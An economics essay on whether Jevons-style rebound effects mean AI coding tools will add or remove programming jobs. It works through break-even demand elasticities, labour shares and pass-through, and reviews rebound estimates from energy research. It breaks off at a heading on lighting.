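# What rebound effect evidence implies for AI-driven displacement of programmers

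## What is the rebound effect, and why is it applied to programmers?

The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that is lost because people use more of something once it becomes cheaper to use. For example, a driver who buys a more economical car may drive further and so save less fuel than expected. Energy economists have studied the effect since about 1980, mostly in heating and driving. More recently, people debating how AI will affect jobs have applied the idea to programmers. AI tools have cut the time a programmer needs to produce working code, so a given piece of software takes less paid work. Programmers could keep their jobs, or even gain some, if buyers respond by ordering much more software, but if buyers order only a little more, the total amount of work falls and fewer people write software for a living.

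### Coal and steam engines

The argument goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the British economist William Stanley Jevons feared that Britain, which depended on coal, would run out of cheap supplies. He disagreed with the many people who thought better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer. He wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it, and that "the very contrary is the truth."

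Jevons began his argument by noting that the coal a trade burns equals its number of factories times the average coal each one burns. If someone invents a blast furnace that needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits in the trade rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Jevons added that even when this doesn't happen within one trade, cheap iron still increases activity in other trades that burn coal.

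By Jevons's table, the work an engine got from a bushel of coal had risen at least tenfold in under a hundred years. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount, while ironmakers' total coal use had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But these figures compare before and after, and much else changed in those decades. Jevons himself estimated that the population had about doubled since 1800, while coal use had risen eightfold. He had no comparable economy without better engines to measure against, so his figures cannot show how much of the growth came from efficiency.

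Two details of Jevons's chapter matter for the modern dispute. First, much of the growth he described came from uses of coal that had previously been too expensive, which economists now call latent demand. Thomas Savery's early steam pump cost too much to run, so Jevons remarked that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." The steam plough was still only marginally affordable in the 1860s. Second, Jevons excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his claim. He expected that families would not go on to burn most of the coal they saved.

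Jevons also made the comparison with workers. Before discussing coal, he used labour-saving machinery as the familiar example of his principle. Machines throw people out of work "for the moment", he argued, but then cheaper products raise demand and widen employment. He believed seamstresses had gained from the sewing machine. He gave no numbers for this and treated it as something his readers already accepted.

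### Rebound, backfire and price elasticity

Modern definitions come from energy research. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies for the UK Energy Research Centre, distinguishes direct from indirect effects. The direct rebound effect is extra use of the cheaper service, such as more driving in an economical car. The indirect rebound effect is extra energy use elsewhere, such as when the driver spends the savings on a flight, or when lower demand for fuel reduces its price and other people burn more. Together they make up the economy-wide rebound effect. Researchers express each effect as a percentage of the expected energy saving.

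A driver who covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 10 litres per 100 kilometres uses 1,000 litres. A new car burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres, so the expected saving is 200 litres. But driving now costs less, so the driver covers 11,000 kilometres and burns 880 litres, saving only 120. The extra driving uses up 80 of the expected 200 litres, a direct rebound of 40%. If the driver spends the leftover money on things that take the equivalent of another 30 litres of fuel to provide, the total rebound is 55%. At 12,500 kilometres the new car burns as much as the old one did, a rebound of 100%. A rebound above 100% is called backfire, or popularly the "Jevons paradox", and means that the efficiency gain raises total use of the resource.

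Sorrell found no support for the idea that efficiency routinely causes backfire, though he thought steam engines were a likely historical case. He also warned that a rebound figure means little without a stated period and boundary, because rebound can differ between a household, an industry and a whole country, and it tends to grow as people adjust.

How much the driver's mileage rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity they buy for each 1% fall in price. If bus fares drop by 10% and people take 5% more trips, the elasticity is 0.5. If they take 20% more trips, it is 2. At an elasticity of 1, passengers spend about as much on buses as before, because the extra trips roughly offset the lower fares. Economists call demand inelastic below 1 and elastic above it.

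Researchers also use elasticity to measure rebound. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, Sorrell explained that studies of driving usually measure how people respond to the cost per mile, which varies mostly with fuel prices, and assume that a more efficient car would have the same effect as cheaper petrol. That assumption is easier to accept for a motorist, who keeps the whole saving, than for a company that orders software from a supplier, because the supplier may keep part of the saving.

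### From coal to code

When the rebound effect is applied to programmers, the resource, instead of fuel, is the working time of developers, the people paid to design, write and maintain software.

| Energy | Software |
|---|---|
| Fuel | Developer hours |
| The service that fuel provides, such as warmth or kilometres driven | Finished software, meaning software delivered and in use |
| A more efficient engine | AI coding tools |
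| Kilometres per litre | Finished software per developer hour |
| Expected fuel saving | Developer hours that the same software no longer requires |
| Direct rebound | Hours spent on extra software that buyers order because it costs less |
| Indirect rebound | Developer hours that arise elsewhere when buyers spend the money they saved |
| Backfire | More developer hours in total than without the tools |

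AI coding tools come in two kinds. A coding assistant suggests code, which a developer accepts, edits or rejects. A coding agent takes on a whole task. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes agents as able to plan from a set of requirements, write and change code, test it, judge the results and decide on the next step, over and over. People increasingly set the goals, limits and standard of quality.

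In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, the computer scientist Cal Newport considers what might happen if one programmer can now do the work of five. Companies might dismiss four out of every five programmers, or software might become so cheap that demand for it grows. To keep all five employed, buyers would have to order five times as much software. If they order three times as much, three of the five jobs survive. Companies then save two jobs instead of the expected four, so the rebound is 50%.

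In energy policy, a rebound of 50% is disappointing because it cancels half of the expected saving. For the programmers, the same rebound means that two in five are out of work. Keeping all of them employed takes a rebound of at least 100%, an outcome energy planners want to avoid. How elastic demand must be to produce that rebound also depends on how much of software's cost is developer pay and how much of any saving reaches the buyer.

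One weakness of the analogy is that software may not need developers in the way that even an efficient steam engine needs coal. If a shopkeeper can get a program by describing it to an AI agent, demand for software can rise sharply while demand for developer hours stays the same. Much of the disagreement is about how often that will happen.

### More developers, or only more software

The programmer Simon Willison raised the possibility in *Jevons paradox* (July 2024) that falling prices for code would massively increase demand for custom software, and with it demand for engineers. Others have since made this claim more confidently.

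Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that AI increases demand for software by lowering costs, improving products and making new ones possible. In his American data, output has grown faster than output per developer for two decades, so the number of developers has risen even though each unit of software needs fewer of them. Earlier tools such as cloud computing and automated testing raised productivity without shrinking the profession, and he sees no reason why a further 50% gain should do so. He says the pattern would break if companies learned to produce software without human labour, or if demand reached satiation, the point at which lower prices attract few new buyers. Demand for cloth reached that point in the twentieth century. He expects neither change soon, because people still have to design new products and check that the code does what the design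 requires.

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues from the buyer's side. He told Tim O'Reilly in O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers* (2026) that engineers have clustered in technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify elsewhere. If agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, projects in marketing, law or accounting become worth funding. Levie made the same point about office work in general in a December 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), predicting that most future AI use will go to things "we don't even do today". Like the steam plough, these are examples of latent demand.

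Levie's second argument, which does not depend on price, is that more code makes a company's systems more complicated, so more engineers must deal with upgrades, outages and security incidents (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn’t*). Even a company that wants no new software might therefore need more people to maintain what it has. Lichtenberg's article accepts that AI is displacing workers inside technology companies, but presents the net effect on jobs in the wider economy as positive.

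In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Stephan Schmidt (2026), who coaches chief technology officers, expects far more software but fewer developers. He argues that many companies lack good ideas for software rather than people to build it, so cheaper building does not give them much more to build. He also thinks that each developer's output is rising faster than demand, and cites a freelancer he knows who handles six projects at once. And he expects the largest new wave of programs to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer and never will. Schmidt built several such tools for himself, including one to run his newsletter. He argues that in Jevons's day every new steam engine needed people to operate it, so jobs grew along with engines and coal use, whereas AI lets software multiply without more developers. His evidence is mostly his own experience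 and that of people he knows, which shows that this can happen but not on what scale.

Some writers fall between these camps. In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake (davidsj) predicts more software engineers than ever, most of whom will not think of themselves as engineers, and possibly less demand for the kind employed today. The programmer Kent Beck makes no prediction, but he raises a complication that is absent from the coal example. If buyers expect software to be cheaper next year, they have a reason to wait, so falling prices could postpone orders as well as create them. Beck suspects that buyers will usually choose cheap experiments over waiting.

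The same dispute extends to other office work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says a "Jevons employment effect" will expand law, accounting and consulting. Angelo (2026), who reported Slok's view in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, asks whether high prices were keeping anyone from buying legal memos and financial models, or whether AI will simply do the existing work with fewer people. He notes that accounting software cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. Slok still held his view in June, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "zero evidence" of job losses from AI.

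### Three meanings of displacement

People in this debate often misunderstand one another because "displacement" can mean three things. It can mean that the total number of developers falls, that the number grows more slowly than it would have without AI, or that particular people lose jobs or never get them, whatever happens to the total.

Displacement can occur in one sense but not another. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 developers, 200 of them juniors. A year later it has 1,020, with 150 juniors and 870 seniors, but without AI it would have had 1,050. Total employment has risen, so there has been no displacement in the first sense. But there are 30 fewer jobs than there would have been, and 50 fewer juniors in work than the year before.

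In the US, employment in programming-heavy occupations kept growing after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but much more slowly than before, according to *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto (2026). The study found that slowdowns in the industries where coders work did not explain the change. Normal Tech's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* puts the gap at about 3 percentage points of growth a year, but notes that the method misses developers who left to work for themselves. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a notable fall in employment among early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations, including software development, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Senior roles also made up 71% of the rise in US software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm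 of the job site Indeed. Postings show whom employers were looking for, though not whom they hired.

Strictly speaking, backfire belongs with the second meaning. When economists revived Jevons's claim in the twentieth century, they compared energy use with what it would have been without the efficiency gain, whereas Jevons had compared his own time with the past. In a market that is growing anyway, the two comparisons can give opposite answers. The invented country above has more developers than a year earlier, but if AI caused the shortfall, its rebound is still below 100%.

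## Under what condition does cheaper software mean more work for developers?

Cheaper software means more work for developers when extra orders add more hours than AI saves on existing ones. The growth in demand this requires is easiest to calculate for an industry where labour is the only cost. Software differs from such an industry in several ways, most of which raise the required growth.

### Labour as the only cost

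Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, worked out the simplest case for cloth. Suppose weavers' wages are the only cost and mills compete until the price equals the cost. If a weaver earns 12 an hour and makes 4 yards in that time, a yard sells for 3. With a loom that lets the weaver make 8 yards, it sells for 1.50. In general:

price = hourly wage / output per hour

hours of work = quantity buyers want at that price / output per hour

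The better loom pulls employment in two directions. Each yard takes half as much work, but buyers want more cloth because it is cheaper. For a small gain, the net result is simple. If output per hour rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1%, and the quantity that buyers want rises by a percentage equal to the price elasticity. Any given quantity takes about 1% less work, so:

percentage change in hours = price elasticity − 1

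At a demand elasticity of 1.5, a 1% gain in productivity raises employment by 0.5%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain lowers employment by 0.5%, because the extra orders offset only half of the expected labor saving, a rebound of 50%. In this simple case the rebound equals the elasticity written as a percentage, so employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds 1, meaning a rebound above 100%.

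At an elasticity of exactly 1, buyers spend the same total on cloth whatever the price, and all of that money goes to wages. Total hours therefore stay the same whether looms improve by 1% or become ten times better.

Bessen assumed that machines let a worker produce more per hour and that every yard of cloth still requires a worker. He thought machines that replace the worker entirely were rare.

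### Developers as one cost among several

A company that produces software pays for servers, licences, project managers, sales staff and offices as well as developers. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* explains why the labour share, the part of total cost that goes on a group of workers, matters. If the group accounts for 20% of cost, a 10% pay rise adds 2% to the total. If it accounts for 80%, the same rise adds 8%. Likewise, a productivity gain reduces total cost more when the group's share is larger. The chapter uses airline pilots as its example of a small share, since fuel and aircraft cost far more than they do. If airlines needed half as many pilots per flight, fares would hardly change, so too few extra passengers would fly to keep the other pilots in work.

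When developers become more productive, their total hours grow only if the price elasticity of demand for software exceeds 1/*s*, where *s* is labour's share of the cost of software. This assumes that the other costs of each piece of software stay the same and that buyers get the whole saving. A 1% rise in productivity then lowers the cost by *s* × 1%, and orders grow by *s* × elasticity, in percent. That growth must exceed 1% to outweigh the hours saved. With a labour share of 60%, the break-even elasticity is about 1.7.

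This formula holds for small gains, and AI coding tools may bring large ones. Take a piece of software that costs 100, of which 60 is developer pay. AI halves the developer hours, so pay falls to 30, and AI fees add 5. The software now costs 75. Because each piece takes half the hours, developers keep all their work only if buyers order twice as many pieces. A fall in price from 100 to 75 is the same as about 29 successive cuts of 1%, and for orders to double over those 29 steps, each step has to bring about 2.4% more. The break-even elasticity is therefore about 2.4. (Exactly, it is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 100/75.)

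The AI fees explain part of the difference between 1.7 and 2.4. Without them, the software would cost 70 and the break-even elasticity would be 1.9. The rest of the difference comes from the size of the gain. Once developer pay has fallen from 60 to 30, it makes up only 43% of that cost of 70, so a further gain lowers the price by a smaller percentage. The price cannot fall below the 45 spent on other costs and AI fees, no matter how productive developers become. If AI cut developer hours by 90%, the software would cost 51, and orders would have to grow tenfold to keep developers' total hours the same, which requires an elasticity of 3.4. The break-even elasticity therefore rises as the tools improve, whereas for cloth it stayed at 1.

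The table shows what happens to developers in the 100-to-75 example at different elasticities, starting from 100 orders and 100 hours.

| Price elasticity | Orders | Developer hours | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 115 | 58 | 15% |
| 1 | 133 | 67 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 154 | 77 | 54% |
| 2 | 178 | 89 | 78% |
| 2.4 | about 200 | about 100 | about 100% |
| 3 | 237 | 119 | 137% |

At an elasticity of 1, which was enough to protect the weavers, developers lose a third of their hours. Buyers still spend the same total, because 100 orders at 100 and 133 orders at 75 both come to about 10,000. But developers now receive 40% of each sale, down from 60%, so their total pay falls from 6,000 to 4,000. The rest of the money goes to AI companies and other suppliers. Buyers would have to spend 50% more on software to restore developers' total pay.

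Schieferdecker leaves open whether lower production costs will increase demand for software disproportionately. Even if they do, developers may still lose work. In this example, at an elasticity of 2, buyers spend a third more on software, but developers' hours fall by 11%.

The break-even elasticity falls again if AI also makes the other work cheaper. In *Contradictory effects of technological change across developed countries*, Blien, Ludewig and Rossen (2023) assume that new technology makes all inputs more productive at once, and derive a threshold of 1 even though labour is not the only cost. In the software example, if AI halved the other 40 as well and cost nothing itself, the price would fall to 50 and the break-even elasticity would return to 1. It therefore matters a good deal to programmers whether AI also speeds up management, testing and customer support.

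### When buyers get only part of the saving

Price pass-through is how much of a fall in production cost reaches the buyer as a lower price. Bessen's mills pass on the whole saving because a rival would otherwise undercut them. A software supplier has less reason to do so if its customers would find it hard to switch.

If a fraction *f* of the saving reaches the buyer, a 1% productivity gain lowers the price by *s* × *f* percent. The break-even elasticity for small gains becomes:

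break-even elasticity = 1 / (*s* × *f*)

With a labour share of 60% and half of the saving passed on to customers, the break-even elasticity is 3.3. In the larger example, the cost still falls from 100 to 75, but the price falls only to 87.5. Orders must still double to keep developers' hours at 100, and this now takes an elasticity of about 5.2. At an elasticity of 2, developers would keep 65 of their 100 hours, compared with 89 if the full saving were passed on.

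Profit margins can change the break-even elasticity, because buyers respond to the percentage fall in the price they pay. Suppose a supplier charges 150 for software, and the cost of producing it falls from 100 to 75. If the supplier always adds 50% to its costs, the price falls by 25% to 112.50, and the break-even elasticity stays at 2.4. Blien and colleagues model prices this way in the simpler version of their argument. If the supplier instead keeps a profit of 50 on each sale, buyers still receive the whole saving of 25, but the price falls by only 17%, to 125, and the break-even elasticity rises to 3.8.

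Developers may also capture part of the saving. If their hourly pay rises by 10% because they have become more productive, the software costs 78 and the break-even elasticity is 2.8. If instead developers who lose their jobs accept lower pay elsewhere in the industry, software becomes cheaper and more of the jobs survive. Blien and colleagues allow for this in one version of their model, where wages fall as unemployment rises. A fall in demand for developers can therefore reduce their pay as well as their numbers.

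The supplier may use the money it keeps to fund new software, or its owners may spend it on something else. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that productivity gains can raise employment in other sectors as well as in the one that became more productive. If a company spends its software savings on advertising, most of the gain goes to people in advertising.

### When developers and other inputs can replace each other

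The calculations above held other costs fixed, but a company can change how it produces things. If developer work becomes cheaper, it may write a program it used to license, or automate a job its support staff did by hand. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. When it is zero, a company needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, just as each lorry needs one driver.

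The British economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, called the demand for plasterers "derived", because it comes from the demand for houses. John Hicks later put the theory into mathematical form. *Labor Demand Elasticities* sets out four rules, now named after both men, for when employers respond strongly to the price of a group of workers:

- Buyers of the final product are sensitive to its price.
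- Employers can easily replace the workers with something else.
- Employers can get more of that replacement without driving up its price.
- The workers' pay is a large part of total cost.

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, proved a formula that combines most of these rules for a competitive industry with two inputs, both available in any quantity at the going price. If the wage falls by 1%, the industry uses more labour by this percentage:

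*s* × price elasticity + (1 − *s*) × substitution elasticity

The left-hand term is the scale effect, in which cheaper labour lowers the price of the product, so people buy more of it. The right-hand term is the substitution effect, in which employers replace other inputs with labour.

The formula also works for productivity. If AI makes an hour of developer time 1% more productive, a company pays about 1% less for the same amount of developer work. It then wants more of that work by the percentage in Hamermesh's formula, but it gets 1% more from every hour. So:

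percentage change in developer hours = *s* × price elasticity + (1 − *s*) × substitution elasticity − 1

When other inputs cannot substitute for labour, the break-even price elasticity of demand is 1/*s*, where *s* is the labour share. With a labour share of 60%, that is 1.7, and it falls to 1.3 if the substitution elasticity is 0.5. With a substitution elasticity of 1, the break-even elasticity is exactly 1 whatever the labour share. If the seller passes on only a fraction *f* of the saving, the break-even elasticity rises by a factor of 1/*f*.

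Higher productivity adds developer jobs exactly when the total response of labour demand to wages is greater than 1. *Labor Demand Elasticities* cites estimates of 0.93 for British plants in 1984 and 1.0 to 1.4 for British coal mines between 1950 and 1980. Taken at face value, these suggest that a productivity gain which acts like a wage cut would leave employment roughly unchanged or raise it a little. But the estimates are decades old, and those plants and mines had different labour shares and customers from software firms.

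They may also be too high for an industry as a whole. In the textbook's example, shoppers switch more readily from one company's carpet to another's than from carpet to wood or vinyl flooring, so a single company faces more elastic demand than the industry does. Similarly, a software company that cuts its prices may win contracts from rivals and hire more developers while the rivals dismiss theirs. Growth at companies that use AI therefore does not show that the industry is growing.

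The rule about the share of total cost has an exception. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains Hicks's finding that a larger labour share strengthens the response only if the price elasticity is higher than the substitution elasticity. This is because, as *s* rises, the formula gives more weight to the price term and less to the substitution term. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found a slip in Hicks's derivation and concluded that one of Marshall's rules does not hold in general.

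### When AI is the replacement

In the productivity formula, easy substitution helps developers because their work has become cheaper relative to everything else. But it hurts them if the other input is AI, which companies can buy in place of developer time.

When one input becomes cheaper, the industry uses more of the other only if the price elasticity of demand for the product exceeds the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. Hamermesh's *Labor Demand Elasticities* illustrates this with teenage and adult workers. If teenagers' wages fall, a restaurant may replace some adults with teenagers, but it can also lower its prices, serve more customers and need more adults. The net effect on adult jobs depends on how easily a teenager can do an adult's job and how many extra customers the lower prices attract.

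Steele and Cruz (2026) write in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that a Jevons effect on jobs requires buyers to respond strongly to price and technology to be a poor substitute for people. In their example, an office produces 10 reports from 10 units of technology and 10 of human work. If the technology becomes twice as efficient, the same staff produce about 13.3 reports when the two inputs are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and about 14.8 when they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 5). Human work per report thus falls by 25% in the first case and 33% in the second, before the office has replaced anyone. With good substitutes, the office also has more reason to cut staff.

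*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage, such as code, and the human effort at the next, such as reviewing it. That is low, so the people who check and release software limit how much AI can add. If AI became cheaper and nothing else changed, a price elasticity of demand for software above 0.25 would be enough for developer hours to rise.

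That figure looks much easier to reach than 2.4, but it covers only how developer hours respond when an AI tool that companies already use gets cheaper. It leaves out the hours lost when AI takes over a task that developers used to do. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, AI can also remove the direct human effort at a stage and leave only the review. The example with halved hours includes such losses, which is one reason its threshold is so much higher. For coding agents that complete whole tasks, the number of hours removed probably matters more than the price of the tool.

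### Cheaper to produce but not cheaper to buy

Each additional yard of cloth takes a weaver's time, but once developers have written an accounting package, selling it to another thousand firms takes very little of theirs. If the supplier halves the subscription price and doubles its customers, it may need no more developers, apart from some extra support work. Developers gain hours when someone pays for new software, which includes new features and changes to old programs. The elasticity that matters to them is therefore how much more new software is commissioned when it costs less to produce.

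The price of a subscription depends only loosely on the cost of development. Suppose a feature would cost a supplier 100,000 to build and bring in 80,000 from new customers. The supplier doesn't build it. If AI cuts the cost to 75,000, the feature becomes worthwhile and developers get the work, though the subscription price has not changed. Someone who looked only at prices would find that the saving had not been passed on to customers and might wrongly conclude that there was no rebound.

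Bessen's case for rising demand does not rest on lower prices alone, so it allows for work created without a new sale. Schieferdecker adds that agents can adapt software to changing circumstances, so a program that a company once left largely alone after delivery could keep changing, which would also create such work.

Companies that write software for their own use keep the whole saving, as a motorist does with a more economical car, so pass-through is complete. But their demand is harder to study because their tools have no market price and few outsiders can see how many they build. Custom software from a competitive supplier, where a client pays for each project, is closest to the worked example.

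New products are easier to count, but an increase in their number does not necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had yet to find them. An app with no users does not count as finished software here, and it is unlikely to pay anyone's salary for long. The study did not cover software that companies build for internal use, where much of the latent demand may lie.

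### What has to be measured

The table below changes one figure at a time in the 100-to-75 example, which shows how sensitive the answer is to each of them.

| Change to the example | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| AI cuts developer hours by three quarters instead of half | 2.7 |
| AI fees are 15 instead of 5 | 4.3 |
| Developer pay is 80 of the original 100 instead of 60 | 1.6 |
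| Buyers get half of the saving | 5.2 |
| Developers do only half of the extra work | 3.8 |
| Orders grow by 20% for reasons unrelated to price | 1.8 |

Researchers need to measure developer hours per unit of finished software, including time spent reviewing, fixing and releasing it. A tool that doubles the speed of writing code does not halve those hours if other work takes up much of the week. Researchers also need the full cost of the software, including AI fees and other costs besides developer pay. To estimate how much of a change in cost is passed on to customers, quotes for comparable projects before and after suppliers adopted AI would be better evidence than subscription prices.

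The price elasticity is harder to estimate because it is not a single number. Bessen borrows an explanation from the nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit. When stone becomes cheaper, people who already build with it gain, and others begin to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. How strongly demand responds at each price depends on how many such uses a slightly lower price would make worthwhile, and that number can shrink as the price falls. An elasticity estimated for a 5% price cut may therefore not hold for a 50% cut. The response also grows over time as customers adjust.

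How much work developers gain depends on the share of the extra software that needs paid developers. If AI halves the developer hours each piece of software takes, orders have to double before developers recover their hours, but they have to triple if AI agents or people who are not programmers produce half of the extra pieces.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes or a new kind of device, so Blien and colleagues keep income growth as a separate term. Such growth can stop the number of developers from falling, which is why it lowers the threshold to 1.8 in the table. It does not reduce displacement measured against a world without AI, because the same growth would have happened there and employed more developers.

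Economists lack timely figures for much of this. According to The Argument, the Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to supply economic data closer to real time.

Bessen's American figures show how counting growth from other sources overstates the elasticity. Software output per developer rose by 150% from 2003 to 2025, or about 4.3% a year, while total output, adjusted for price changes, grew by about 9.3% a year. Assuming prices fell as fast as productivity rose, the elasticity would be a little over 2 if lower prices caused all the output growth, about 1.2 if output would have grown by 4% a year anyway, and below 0.8 if it would have grown by 6% anyway. In the last case, Bessen's simple model implies that each productivity gain would have eliminated some developers' jobs, even though the total number of jobs kept rising.

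## How large is the rebound when energy, light or transport gets cheaper?

As with Bessen's figures, energy economists have long had to separate the extra demand that efficiency causes from growth that would have happened anyway. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count. Rebound in driving averages between about 10% and 30%. Household studies that also count what people do with the money they save average about 50%, and some estimates for whole economies reach 100%. British demand for light in the nineteenth century responded even more strongly.

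Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, describe two careless forecasts. The first is that a 10% gain in efficiency will cut energy use by 10%, which is right only if people use no more light or heat when it gets cheaper (a rebound of zero). The second is that energy use will stay the same because the price of fuel has not changed, which requires a rebound of 100%. Predicting that doubling developers' productivity will halve their number also assumes a rebound of zero.

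### Driving and household energy

Most estimates of direct rebound are elasticities. Stapleton et al. (2015) measure direct rebound as the percentage increase in use of an energy service, such as kilometres driven, when efficiency rises by 1%. Many researchers use the response to fuel costs instead, on the assumption Sorrell described.

Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek (2016), in *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport*, pooled 1,138 such estimates from 76 studies for the OECD. The direct rebound averaged about 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run. A larger long-run effect makes sense because drivers can at first only take extra trips, but over several years they can also choose a home further from work. Estimates varied with income, petrol prices and the statistical method. Stapleton et al. add that most of the evidence on driving comes from the United States, where fuel is cheap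 and people drive a lot, so it may not hold elsewhere.

Studies that count kilometres driven can miss changes in the car itself. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2024, published 2026), a review for Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, drew on interviews with people from industry and universities. Interviewees said carmakers often use the weight saved by lighter materials for bigger batteries or extra electronics. Cheaper programming could similarly lead to more features for the same customers, which a count of programs sold would miss.

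A second approach compares the change in efficiency with actual energy use. Ray Galvin did this for European homes in 2014 and estimated a rebound of 18%. Stern (2020) points out in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* that this method measures the efficiency gain well but not its effect on energy use, because incomes and energy prices were also changing.

Neither approach accounts for how households spend the money they save. To include this spending, researchers estimate how people divide extra money among goods, then calculate the energy needed to produce those goods using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. With this method, Chitnis and Sorrell estimated that the total rebound for British households, measured in greenhouse gas emissions, was 41% for savings on gas, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel.

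Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates*, combined 1,118 estimates from 43 household studies. The total rebound, direct plus indirect, averaged 41% to 52%. They found that the type of data, the scenario and the estimation method explained some of the large differences between studies, so part of the spread reflects researchers' choices rather than how households behave.

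The input-output method can also produce results that are hard to believe. *Worldwide Rebound Effects* (Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire-González, 2025) applied it to 43 countries and five groups of other countries, and found backfire in 56% of these economies when all kinds of household energy became more efficient and in 81% when only coal did. The country results that accompany the journal version (Freire-González, Chen and Bordón-Lesme, 2026) show rebounds of 414% for Germany, 25% for neighbouring Austria and 67,965% for coal in Turkey.

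The results also depend on how the researchers assume households spend the savings. For British households, the rebound is 95% if they spend the money in the same proportions as their existing spending, but 35% if they spend it the way people tend to spend extra income. The input data also look doubtful. In them, Chinese households spent €778 million on electricity in 2015, or roughly half a euro per person. The study's finding of backfire in most countries therefore deserves little weight.

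### Whole economies

Economy-wide estimates are larger mainly because they count more ways for energy use to grow. A factory that needs less energy can cut its prices and sell more at home and abroad. Fuel may also become cheaper for everyone. Higher productivity raises incomes, and people spend part of the gain on things that take energy to make.

Economists usually study these effects with computable general equilibrium models. These are systems of equations for producers, consumers and trade in which prices and wages adjust to each other. The researcher runs the model with and without an efficiency gain and compares energy use. Historical data never allow such a clean comparison. But both runs are simulated, and the results depend on numbers the researcher has to assume, such as how easily firms can replace labour or machinery with energy.

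*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies that used such models. The average rebound was 58% and the median 55%, but results ranged from about 12% to over 200% when researchers varied their assumptions. Two of the studies simulated the same 5% energy efficiency gain across all production sectors and found a rebound of about 30% for the UK but over 130% for Scotland, largely because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and cheaper production wins it customers there. A study of Germany found a smaller rebound for the world than for Germany alone, because German firms took business from foreign rivals. Developers in one country could gain work in the same way while developers elsewhere lose it.

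The other main approach is to look for the effect in historical data. Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) tracked energy use, output and energy prices in the United States. They treated a fall in energy use as an efficiency gain if output, prices and past trends could not explain it. After such a fall, energy use returned to its old level in about four years, a rebound of about 100%. The weakness of this method is that the unexplained falls could have had other causes.

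Small choices in a statistical model can also greatly change the estimated rebound. Adetutu and colleagues (2016) studied 55 countries and found a rebound of 90% in the short run but minus 36% in the long run, meaning that energy use eventually fell by more than the efficiency gain. Stern explains that their model assumes the long-run response is a fixed multiple of the short-run response, about 13 in their data. This turned a small short-run fall in energy use into a very large long-run one.

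Brockway and colleagues calculated an average rebound of 71% across the 12 studies that did not use a general equilibrium model, and concluded that more than half of expected energy savings may disappear. Gillingham and colleagues were less pessimistic in 2013, arguing that economy-wide rebound was at most 60% and calling backfire (rebound above 100%) a distraction. Stern gives most credit to a model by Rausch and Schwerin (2018), which found a rebound of 102% for the United States between 1960 and 2011. He concedes that it is easy to question whether either that study or his own with Bruns and Moneta isolated an efficiency gain. In Rausch and Schwerin's model, cheaper and more efficient equipment always raises energy use, so the data determine only the size of the increase. In a 2025 encyclopedia entry, Stern still called for more research to confirm or refute the estimates near 100%.

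For industry, DESNZ found only 17 usable studies, and their results varied most by method. General equilibrium models gave rebounds of 18% to 134%, and statistical studies of individual firms gave 20% to more than 200%. Macroeconometric models, which use equations estimated from past national data, gave 1% to 25%. Nine short-run estimates averaged 70%, higher than for households, though the reviewers thought the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion. Many of the models assume efficiency improvements cost nothing, which probably exaggerates the rebound. A firm that has to buy a new furnace has less of the saving left to pass on, as does a software company that pays AI fees.

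### Three centuries of lighting

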